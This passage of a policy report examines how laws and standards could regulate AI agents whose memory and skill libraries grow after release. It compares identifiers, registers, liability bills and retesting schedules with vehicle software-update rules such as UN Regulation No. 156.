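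Official guidance defines agents, but not consistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used at least two definitions for the same project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". When NIST invited comments on the paper, it described agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks", which could cover a spam filter. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is more specific. It describes agents as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal" and typically consist of a model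 and "scaffolding software that equips it with tools".

*Mind The Gap* proposes a definition of agents based on the documentation of six developers. Under this definition, an agent pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", with little human intervention once someone has set the objectives.

Case A's agent meets all these definitions, and would have met them on its first day, when its library was empty. Only one official definition, in China's guidelines, mentions memory, but it doesn't depend on how much the agent remembers. A definition can therefore determine which products a law covers, but the law needs a separate rule to address growth in an agent's capabilities.

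A law that defines agents by a high level of autonomy may also cover too few of them. *Mind The Gap* warns that a law covering only Levels 4 and 5 of one autonomy scale would exempt Level 3 agents, which plan and carry out several steps "without persistence" but use tools in a loop. A company might claim Level 3 for an agent that starts afresh on every job, even if the agent reads from a shared skill library each time.

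### Identifiers and registers

An aircraft's tail number lets a regulator look up that aircraft's incidents and repairs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose something similar for AI. They would give an ID to each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session, because two instances of the same system can behave differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. The scheme would work like this:

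1. When a user starts a session, the deployer (the company running the system) creates an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance.
2. The deployer links the identifier to a system card, a record of incidents, and the IDs of any instances this one came from or created.
3. The agent presents its ID when it uses an outside service, such as a bank or telephone company.
4. If the agent misbehaves, the service reports the ID to the deployer, which can investigate and shut down that instance.

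In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, to make scam calls. The police can follow the links between the agents' IDs back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this more slowly by tracing internet addresses. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without IDs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a similar identifier that would link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

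Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, a growing store would not change an agent's ID, so Case A's library could gain a thousand skills and the ID would stay the same. The system's part of the ID changes if the deployer switches the underlying model or someone fine-tunes it. A user who reloads a saved session keeps the old ID. The scheme's basic definition of an instance leaves out memory, although an ID could include external memory as an attribute.

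A shared library also complicates the links between instances. Chan and colleagues treat two instances as independent unless they interact or affect something they share. When two instances merge, the new one gets its own ID with links to both. In Case A, each session draws on lessons from other customers' sessions, so it resembles a merger of all those sessions. After a year, a new session might have links to tens of thousands of earlier ones, too many to help an investigator much.

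They suggest in a footnote that an identifier could refer to an instance as it operated between two points in time, which would be more useful here. An investigator could then use a dated log of the library to find out which skills the agent had on the day of an attack, without having to decide whether it was still the same agent.

A register would go further by putting agents on an official list. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Noam Kolt, one of Chan's co-authors, has surveyed ways to make agents visible, including real-time monitoring, activity logs and identifiers comparable to business registrations. Werbach proposes tiers of registration modelled on corporate law. Registration could handle an agent's growth in the same way as a company's. A company keeps its registration number while its staff and assets change, but it has to file regular accounts and report certain changes.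 A registered agent could likewise keep its number and file regular reports on its store.

EU law provides for a register of high-risk AI systems. The register also includes systems that have a use on the EU's list of sensitive uses but that their providers have assessed as not high-risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that the register records only that a system exists and who provides it. It doesn't cover the data the system acts on, and it leaves out agents with no listed use, which are probably most agents.

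In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). His bill was still in preparation on 29 June (PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026)). The fiduciary duty would still cover an agent that adds to its memory, tools or skills, but the registry would go out of date unless someone rechecked the agents on it. A narrower federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose (MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026)).

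### Frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore has the broadest official framework for agents outside the EU and China. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including agents from another company, so it would cover Case A's company, Case B's start-up and their business customers.

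Singapore's agentic AI governance framework advises organisations to give agents only the tools and data they need, and to give each agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or user. It also advises them to consider memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful entries in a memory store (Mondaq). Version 1.5, published in May, added guidance on managing agents' identities, controlling changes and monitoring agents that use outside tools. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies gave feedback and that the new version includes case studies from PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. The case studies show how organisations have put the framework into practice (Baker McKenzie, 2026), which is evidence that large companies can use it, but not that it prevents harm.

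NIST's work is narrower. The agency launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)). Booth and colleagues' concept paper concentrates on how an organisation's computers can identify an agent and determine what it may do. They ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether its permissions can change automatically when it gets new tools. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, but NIST is still asking whether a demonstration would be worthwhile.

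The project leaves out outside agents from untrusted sources and systems that only retrieve text for a model, so it might miss a company like the one in Case B if that company only supplied memories to its customers' agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks don't bind companies but often influence supervisors and procurement standards.

To address the identity problem, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a temporary, unique identity. It observes that agents are short-lived, update themselves and may serve many users at once. Temporary identities limit the damage if someone steals an agent's credentials. But Case A's library outlasts every job, so a thousand agents with different identities could all use the same dangerous skill. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which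 work within one organisation, from global ones, which work across the internet. An investigator would probably need global identifiers to trace a skill from one of the start-up's customers to another.

### Liability, security and duties at inference time

Some state bills avoid the identity problem by making companies liable for harm. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that New Jersey's A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products, and that a provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. If a chatbot's memory led it to injure a user, the provider could not escape liability by showing that it had tested the chatbot carefully at launch. The bill was in committee in November.

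Vermont's *H.792* (2026) comes closest to mentioning learned ability. It defines a product's "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in a product". That wording could cover what Case A's agent learns after release. But the definition also refers to the process "used to produce the product", so a court might limit it to abilities present at the time of sale. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as referral to a committee in January 2026.

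The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590*, another product liability bill, would make a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer made a "material and substantial change" to a product. Adding a large skill library could be such a change, so a company like the one in Case B could be liable as a developer even though it had trained nothing. The bill went to a committee in February.

Liability gives a company a reason to test its store but doesn't require testing, and a small start-up may be unable to pay for the damage from a disaster. A federal bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead create security standards for companies to follow. They introduced it after the attack on Hugging Face (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

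Other proposals would impose duties each time a model runs, using the inference-time controls that Ansari rates. One idea is to extend "know your customer" checks to companies that serve models. Egan and Heim proposed these checks for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Those companies have a few large customers, whereas a company that serves a model receives huge numbers of small, automated requests. It could easily identify Case B's start-up as its customer, but not the thousands of businesses that the start-up serves.

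The table shows how the main proposals would apply.

| Proposal | What it regulates | Who has the duty | Trigger | When the store grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' IDs | Each instance | Deployer | A new session | The ID stays the same |
| Register modelled on companies | Each agent | Whoever registers it | Registration | Depends on what the register requires in later reports |
| Singapore's framework | Deployed agents | Any organisation that deploys one (voluntary) | Deployment | Change controls and monitoring apply |
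| NIST's project | Agents' access to an organisation's systems | The organisation (voluntary) | A request for access | Permissions may need updating |
| New Jersey's bill | A chatbot as a product | Provider | Injury to a user | The provider is liable for any injury that results |
| Inference-time controls | Each run of a model | Whoever serves the model | Each request | Controls continue, but cover only the entries sent to the model |

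Few of these ideas have had a real test. The EU's main duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet, and the American bills are not law. Companies already use the technology behind most of Ansari's controls, but largely for their own purposes, so this is little evidence of how well the controls would work against a company that wanted to evade them.

### When a changed agent becomes a new one

A regulator that wanted to keep testing agents as they learned could require retesting at fixed intervals, when an agent's measured ability changes, or when its permissions or tools change.

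The simplest rule is a fixed interval, such as treating every agent as new after 90 days. Case A's company has one shared library, so it would need about four assessments a year. If each cost $200,000, an invented figure, the total would be $800,000, whether or not the agent had learned anything. Case B's start-up would pay the same for its shared skills, which might be more than it could afford.

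Between assessments, the agent can improve unnoticed. If its score on a hacking test rises by r points a month and T months pass between tests, the regulator needs a safety margin of at least

r × T.

If an agent's score rises by two points a month, testing it every three months requires a margin of six points. Testing twice as often halves the margin but doubles the cost. This assumes steady growth, but a single skill can improve an agent suddenly, as in SkillsBench's flood-forecasting task. If Case A's agent saved an equally useful hacking skill the day after an assessment, nobody would have to reassess it for about three months.

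Measured ability is closer to what the law is meant to regulate. The agent would count as new once its score had risen by, for example, five points since the last full assessment, so several smaller rises could together reach that threshold.

Small changes are hard to measure, though. Suppose an agent succeeds on about half of n independent tasks, and the company later repeats the test with n new tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

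√(0.5 ÷ n).

With 100 tasks in each test, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about seven points, so a change has to exceed roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Tests of this size can just detect the average gain of 16.6 points from expert skills in SkillsBench. Detecting a change of five points would take about 800 tasks per test. Using the same tasks in both tests would reduce that number, but the agent might have saved the answers from the first test.

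Case A's company could run such tests on its own agent. Case B's start-up would have to repeat them for each model it uses, and again whenever a developer updated one, because the same library can help one model much more than another. Both companies would miss any ability the tests didn't cover. They would also need a schedule for retesting, since they couldn't detect a change in score without measuring it again.

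A change in permissions or tools is much easier to detect. For example, Case A's agent would count as new when the company connected it to a port's payment system, and a log of permissions would be enough to show this. In Case B, customers usually decide which systems their agents can use. A customer could connect an agent to its bank account without telling the start-up, so this duty would work better if it fell on the customer.

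This rule would miss an agent that learned to use its existing tools better. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, wrote its improvements with its two original tools. An agent with permission to run commands can use almost any program it can write. If every script in a skill counted as a new tool, Case A's agent might become a new agent every day. But it might never become one, however much it learned, if the rule counted only permissions granted by a person.

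The three rules would work better together. They could require a short test as soon as a system gets a new permission, or after a fixed interval if its permissions have not changed. If the score had risen enough since the last full assessment, the company would have to do another full assessment. Most updates would then need little testing, although a sudden improvement between tests could still go undetected.

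### As many versions as users

These calculations are manageable for a single shared library. But Wilf-Townsend expects that if models change as people use them, there will be at least as many models as users, and that regulators may want to examine individual versions. Separate memories can also create many versions. If Case B's start-up has 10,000 customers, each with its own memory, it is running 10,000 slightly different agents.

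Testing all of them every 90 days would take about 40,000 tests a year. Even at $500 for an automated test, that comes to $20 million. A regulator could test a random sample instead. If a fraction f of the agents has acquired a dangerous ability, a sample of n will include at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of 10,000 agents have an ability, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one agent has it, the chance is 3%. Sampling can therefore detect a problem that affects many customers, such as a bad skill in the shared library, but it will usually miss something dangerous that only one customer's agent has learned.

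Identifiers could help to find that customer. If an agent behaved suspiciously, a bank or website could report its ID, and the regulator could then examine that instance and others linked to it. But this would happen only after the fact, and only if the agent had presented a genuine ID.

### Privacy, small deployers and agents without a provider

Examining an agent's memory may mean reading its user's private information. Ansari notes that monitoring each request raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Agent IDs could also let companies track a long-lived agent across services, much as cookies track people across websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

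Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different parties, so that only the authorities might learn who a user is. They also suggest that an auditor could test how an agent behaves instead of reading its history. With a memory store, the auditor would run the test with the memory attached and report only the score. The auditor would learn much less about the user, but might not find out which entry had caused a problem.

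Privacy rules can also conflict with tracing. New Jersey's bill would generally limit chat log retention to two years, so a company could still have a skill after deleting the conversation it came from. A dated record of which instance wrote each skill would preserve some of the evidence without keeping the conversation.

Small deployers may struggle with any of these duties. Vermont's bill doesn't count a business as a deployer if it has either fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, so a company with 15 employees and a million users would be excluded. Case B's start-up might still have duties as a developer, which the bill defines to include anyone who designs or substantially modifies an AI system. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would start by giving voluntary guidance to companies that build on others' models and placing duties on the original developers. Duties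 could also depend on what an agent can access. Keeping a log is cheap enough to require of almost everyone, while the expensive tests could apply only to agents with access to payments, critical infrastructure or similar systems.

Rules for agents would also overlap with laws on particular uses. The news site Forkast describes a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires companies using automated systems for important decisions to guard against discrimination and assess the effects. If Case A's agent sorted job applications, such a law could cover that use regardless of what the agent had learned. A second set of rules for the same agent might add only paperwork. But a hiring law doesn't require anyone to check whether a recruitment agent has become good at hacking, so the overlap is smallest for the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

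General liability law also leaves a gap. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that agents have no legal personhood and that it is hard to hold a person responsible for what an autonomous agent does. California has closed part of this gap with AB 316, which Forkast reports stops developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Open-source agents are the hardest for laws to cover. Someone can run OpenClaw with an open-weight model on a home computer, download skills from ClawHub and let the agent write more. No company provides the finished agent or sees its stored memory, tools and skills. *Back to the Future*, by NIST's identity specialists, recommends running local agents inside a secure scaffold or a sandbox, but a user who wants to misuse an agent has no reason to follow that advice.

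Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that issues IDs to people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. Banks, telephone companies and other services could then restrict agents without an ID. Ansari finds that some controls outside the model still work after a user has fine-tuned away its safeguards, though none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Requiring an ID also wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into a bank's computers instead of requesting a payment.

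## Vehicle software updates as a precedent

Car makers already have to decide when a changed product still counts as the one that passed its tests. A car sold in 2024 may run different braking software in 2026, and its owner expects the brakes to be at least as safe as before. Regulators in Europe and Japan check both the car and how its maker manages such updates. Regulators in the United States mostly step in after someone has found a defect. Either approach could be adapted to regulate agents whose memory and skills grow after release.

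### Approving the car and the maker's procedures

In much of the world, a maker can't sell a new type of car until a government authority has approved it. The authority has a representative vehicle tested against separate regulations on matters such as braking, steering and lighting, and its approval covers every car of the same type. This system suited cars that left the factory in their final form. In June 2020 a UN forum adopted Regulation No. 156, which lets a maker change a car's software after sale while keeping the car within its approval. Zastrow (2021) explains in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* that makers wanted to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road.

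The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and release updates. The British approval authority examines these procedures and interviews the people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Under the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. The authority must also test a vehicle to confirm that the maker has done what its documents describe. Regulation No. 156 covers both the firm and the product, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the firm instead of the product.

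Each set of software that matters to an approval can have its own identifier, called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. For example, the identifier for steering software, which Regulation No. 79 covers, includes "79" and a version number. The maker keeps a register of all the software covered by each identifier, with a checksum for each version. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

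Before releasing an update, the maker must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved. It must check whether the update adds or enables functions the car didn't have at approval, and whether the old test results still cover the modified car. The maker must keep a record of every update, even one it considers irrelevant to the approval, so an auditor can later question that decision.

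### One update to the brakes

Suppose a carmaker rewrites its anti-lock braking software so that its cars stop sooner on wet roads. The identifiers below are invented, but they follow Zastrow's steering example.

1. The maker records the purpose of the update and the systems it may affect. Stability control and automatic emergency braking may both depend on the same software.
2. It compares the change with the braking approval. In the basic test under Regulation No. 13-H, a car travelling at v = 100 km/h must stop within 0.1v + 0.006v² = 70 metres, and there are further tests for anti-lock systems. The old results may no longer cover the new software.
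3. The maker notifies the approval authority, which can accept that the existing approval still covers the car or require a further test report.
4. The car passes, and the authority extends the approval. The certificate changes from extension 00 to extension 01, and the identifier from R13HSWIN 0007 to R13HSWIN 0008.
5. The maker checks that the update is compatible with each car's last known configuration, informs the owners and installs it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the old version or enter a safe state.
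6. At a later roadworthiness inspection, the inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and check that the authority has approved that version.

An update to the car's music player would normally go through only the first two steps. The maker would record the update, but the braking identifier would stay the same.

Regulators are still building parts of this system. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, would add provisions on software identification to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking. The car makers' association OICA objected at a September meeting that more than 100 regulations would need amending, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026). Germany has also reported difficulties with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified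 the maker's procedures and another approved its vehicle.

According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, Regulation No. 156 has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers update approved features after registration, and since July 2024 to other new types. It has applied to newly built complete vehicles that receive such updates only since July 2026. It is too early to know whether the regulation makes cars safer.

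### Recalls by software in the United States

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so they don't need the government's approval before selling a car or updating its software. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the maker must recall it and provide a remedy. In November 2026 Stellantis recalled about 83,000 Ram pickup trucks over a defect in their anti-lock brake software, as Gunn (2026) reports in *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*.

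Carmakers can now carry out some recalls by software update, without a visit to a garage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had equipped with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the total at 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla had dealt with 1,821,966 of them, or 90%, by the first quarterly report in 2024, and 2,007,492, or 99%, by the end of 2025.

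But the remedy many of the cars received may not have worked well enough. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating it after 20 crashes involving updated cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. In one of the agency's tests, with the camera that watches the driver obscured, the update did not change how the warnings began (PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024)). NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made other, apparently related changes outside the recall. A carmaker that decides whether an update is an improvement or a safety remedy has much the same discretion as an AI developer that decides whether it has "substantially modified" a model.

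A similar problem arose with Waymo's driverless cars, some of which had passed school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo said it had finished installing new software by mid-November 2025, and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles the following month. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation because most incidents had happened after the software was installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

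Other remote updates have satisfied the agency. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an investigation into a loss of power steering after Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars and corrected the fault remotely. The agency also closed an investigation into a feature for moving parked cars by smartphone. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that Tesla made six updates during that investigation, which the agency accepted without a recall.

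Although these few prominent cases don't show how often software remedies fail, they show that a company can update nearly all its products without solving the problem. NHTSA could find this out because crashes and traffic violations are visible and usually limited in scale. Waiting for incidents would be much riskier with an agent that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### China and automated driving

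China's mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026 (SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity, Software Updates, and Automated Driving Data*). Finite State, a software security company, says it applies to new vehicle types from that date and to existing types by January 2028. Like Regulation No. 156, the standard requires vehicle makers to have a software update management system.

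Automated driving is harder to regulate this way, because no fixed set of tests can include every situation on the road. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. Makers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They must also have a safety management system that covers the product's whole life and monitor the product after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

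The rules come in two versions. One is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, for countries that use type approval. The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified (United Nations (2026)). That period was still running in early December. The other version, a global technical regulation, also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States, but each country must put it into its own law. In March, China published its own safety standard for highly automated vehicles, which also includes an assessment of the maker's safety case (IGARR's *China* (2026)).

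American medical-device law lets regulators approve some changes in advance. A maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the changes it intends to make to a device's AI software, how it will test them and what effects they might have. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that this may particularly help devices designed to evolve. The EU AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes to high-risk systems works similarly. Both suit a product with a defined purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, because its maker can say in advance which changes would improve it and how to measure them, but the maker of a general agent would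 find this much harder.

### Applying the vehicle rules to Case A

Case A's company could easily keep a version register. A common checksum is 32 bytes long, so the checksums for a library of 1,000 skills would take up only 32 kilobytes. The register would give an investigator the dated log needed after an attack, but the checksums would show only that two versions differed, not whether one was more dangerous.

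An audited change process would also carry over. An authority could examine how the company reviews new skills, who can approve them, and how quickly it can remove a bad one. In principle, the company can return to an earlier version just by restoring the old files. But the agent may have used the bad skill to write others, so the company would also need a record of where each skill came from.

The duty to classify each change would be the most useful part of Regulation No. 156 to apply to AI agents. The American state laws let large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification. Under a similar rule, the company would have to record for every update whether its earlier safety tests still covered the agent. The table shows how such a rule might apply.

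| Change to Case A's agent | Closest vehicle example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects a spelling mistake in a skill | An update to the music player | A record of the decision |
| It adds a skill that greatly improves the agent's hacking | New braking software | Notice to the authority, new tests and an extended approval |
| It replaces the underlying model | A redesigned braking system | New tests, and perhaps a new approval |
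| The agent saves a skill during a customer's job | None | No release for the company to classify |

The last row describes the main difficulty. Regulation No. 156 defines an update as a "package used to upgrade software to a new version". A maker prepares that package and decides when to release it, while Case A's agent may save hundreds of skills a day without anyone at the company making a decision. Reviewing 500 skills a day at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, the daily work of more than ten people.

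The company could avoid this by releasing new skills in batches. They would go into a queue, and the agent could not load them for other customers until the company had tested the whole batch and released it as a numbered version. With weekly releases, a batch would contain 3,500 skills, and each would wait three and a half days on average. Testing them together would also reveal skills that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. If one skill sharply raised the agent's score on a hacking test, the company could find it in about 12 rounds by testing half of the remaining candidates each time, provided the tests were precise enough to detect the change in every round.

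China's November notice on phones with preinstalled agents already requires a plan and an expert evaluation before an online upgrade. Case A's company could follow a similar procedure for its shared library if it held changes in a queue. But customers would lose some of the benefit of an agent that learns quickly. A queue also makes little sense for a customer's private memory, because a clerk who corrects the agent on Monday expects it to remember the correction on Tuesday.

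### Where the comparison fails

Type approval depends on one vehicle representing all the others of its type. Cars of the same type can have different equipment, but the maker knows the possible combinations. Once each customer's agent has a private memory, no single agent represents the rest. A regulator could approve the software that all the agents share and limit what the memories may contain, for example by banning executable code. The agents might still behave differently, because even a note in plain text can change what an agent does.

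When the store belongs to a third party, it is unclear who counts as the maker. Vehicle law mostly holds the company that makes the vehicle responsible, even though it buys many parts from suppliers. Case B's start-up assembles a finished service from its own library and another company's model, so it resembles the car maker, and the model's developer resembles an engine supplier. The precedent therefore favours giving duties to the start-up, which the American state laws don't do. But the developer may update the model remotely at any time, and the start-up would then have to check its whole library with the updated model.

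Vehicles built in stages raise similar problems. One company may make a van that another turns into an ambulance, and regulators are still discussing how the update rules should apply to both. In the EU, these vehicles don't have to meet the software update rules until July 2029.

An agent also lacks the measurable features that make it possible to approve a car's braking system. Engineers know which control units affect stopping distance, so they can give the software in those units its own identifier. In a general agent, almost any skill might contribute to almost any task, because the scaffold selects what to load each time. A regulator could set a limit, such as a 10% success rate on a hacking test, but a low score on one set of targets predicts performance on other targets much less reliably than a stopping distance on one road predicts braking on other roads.

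Even for vehicles, common criteria for acceptable updates have been hard to write. In 2021 a British expert told the UN's working party on automated vehicles that no global technical regulation on updates was planned, because the acceptance criteria would depend on how each vehicle was equipped (GlobalAutoRegs).

The new rules for automated driving are therefore a closer precedent for general agents than the braking rules. Like a general agent, a driverless car has to handle situations its maker didn't foresee, and a safety case doesn't require a complete list of tests. Case A's company could argue that its agent would remain safe within certain limits on its tools and skills, and then monitor whether the argument still held as the library grew. The EU's Model Report already requires an argument of this kind about a model's risks. Monitoring would be the weak point, because an agent on a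 customer's own servers could learn something dangerous without the company or the regulator seeing any sign of it, whereas a driverless car that passes a school bus does so on a public road, where others can see it.
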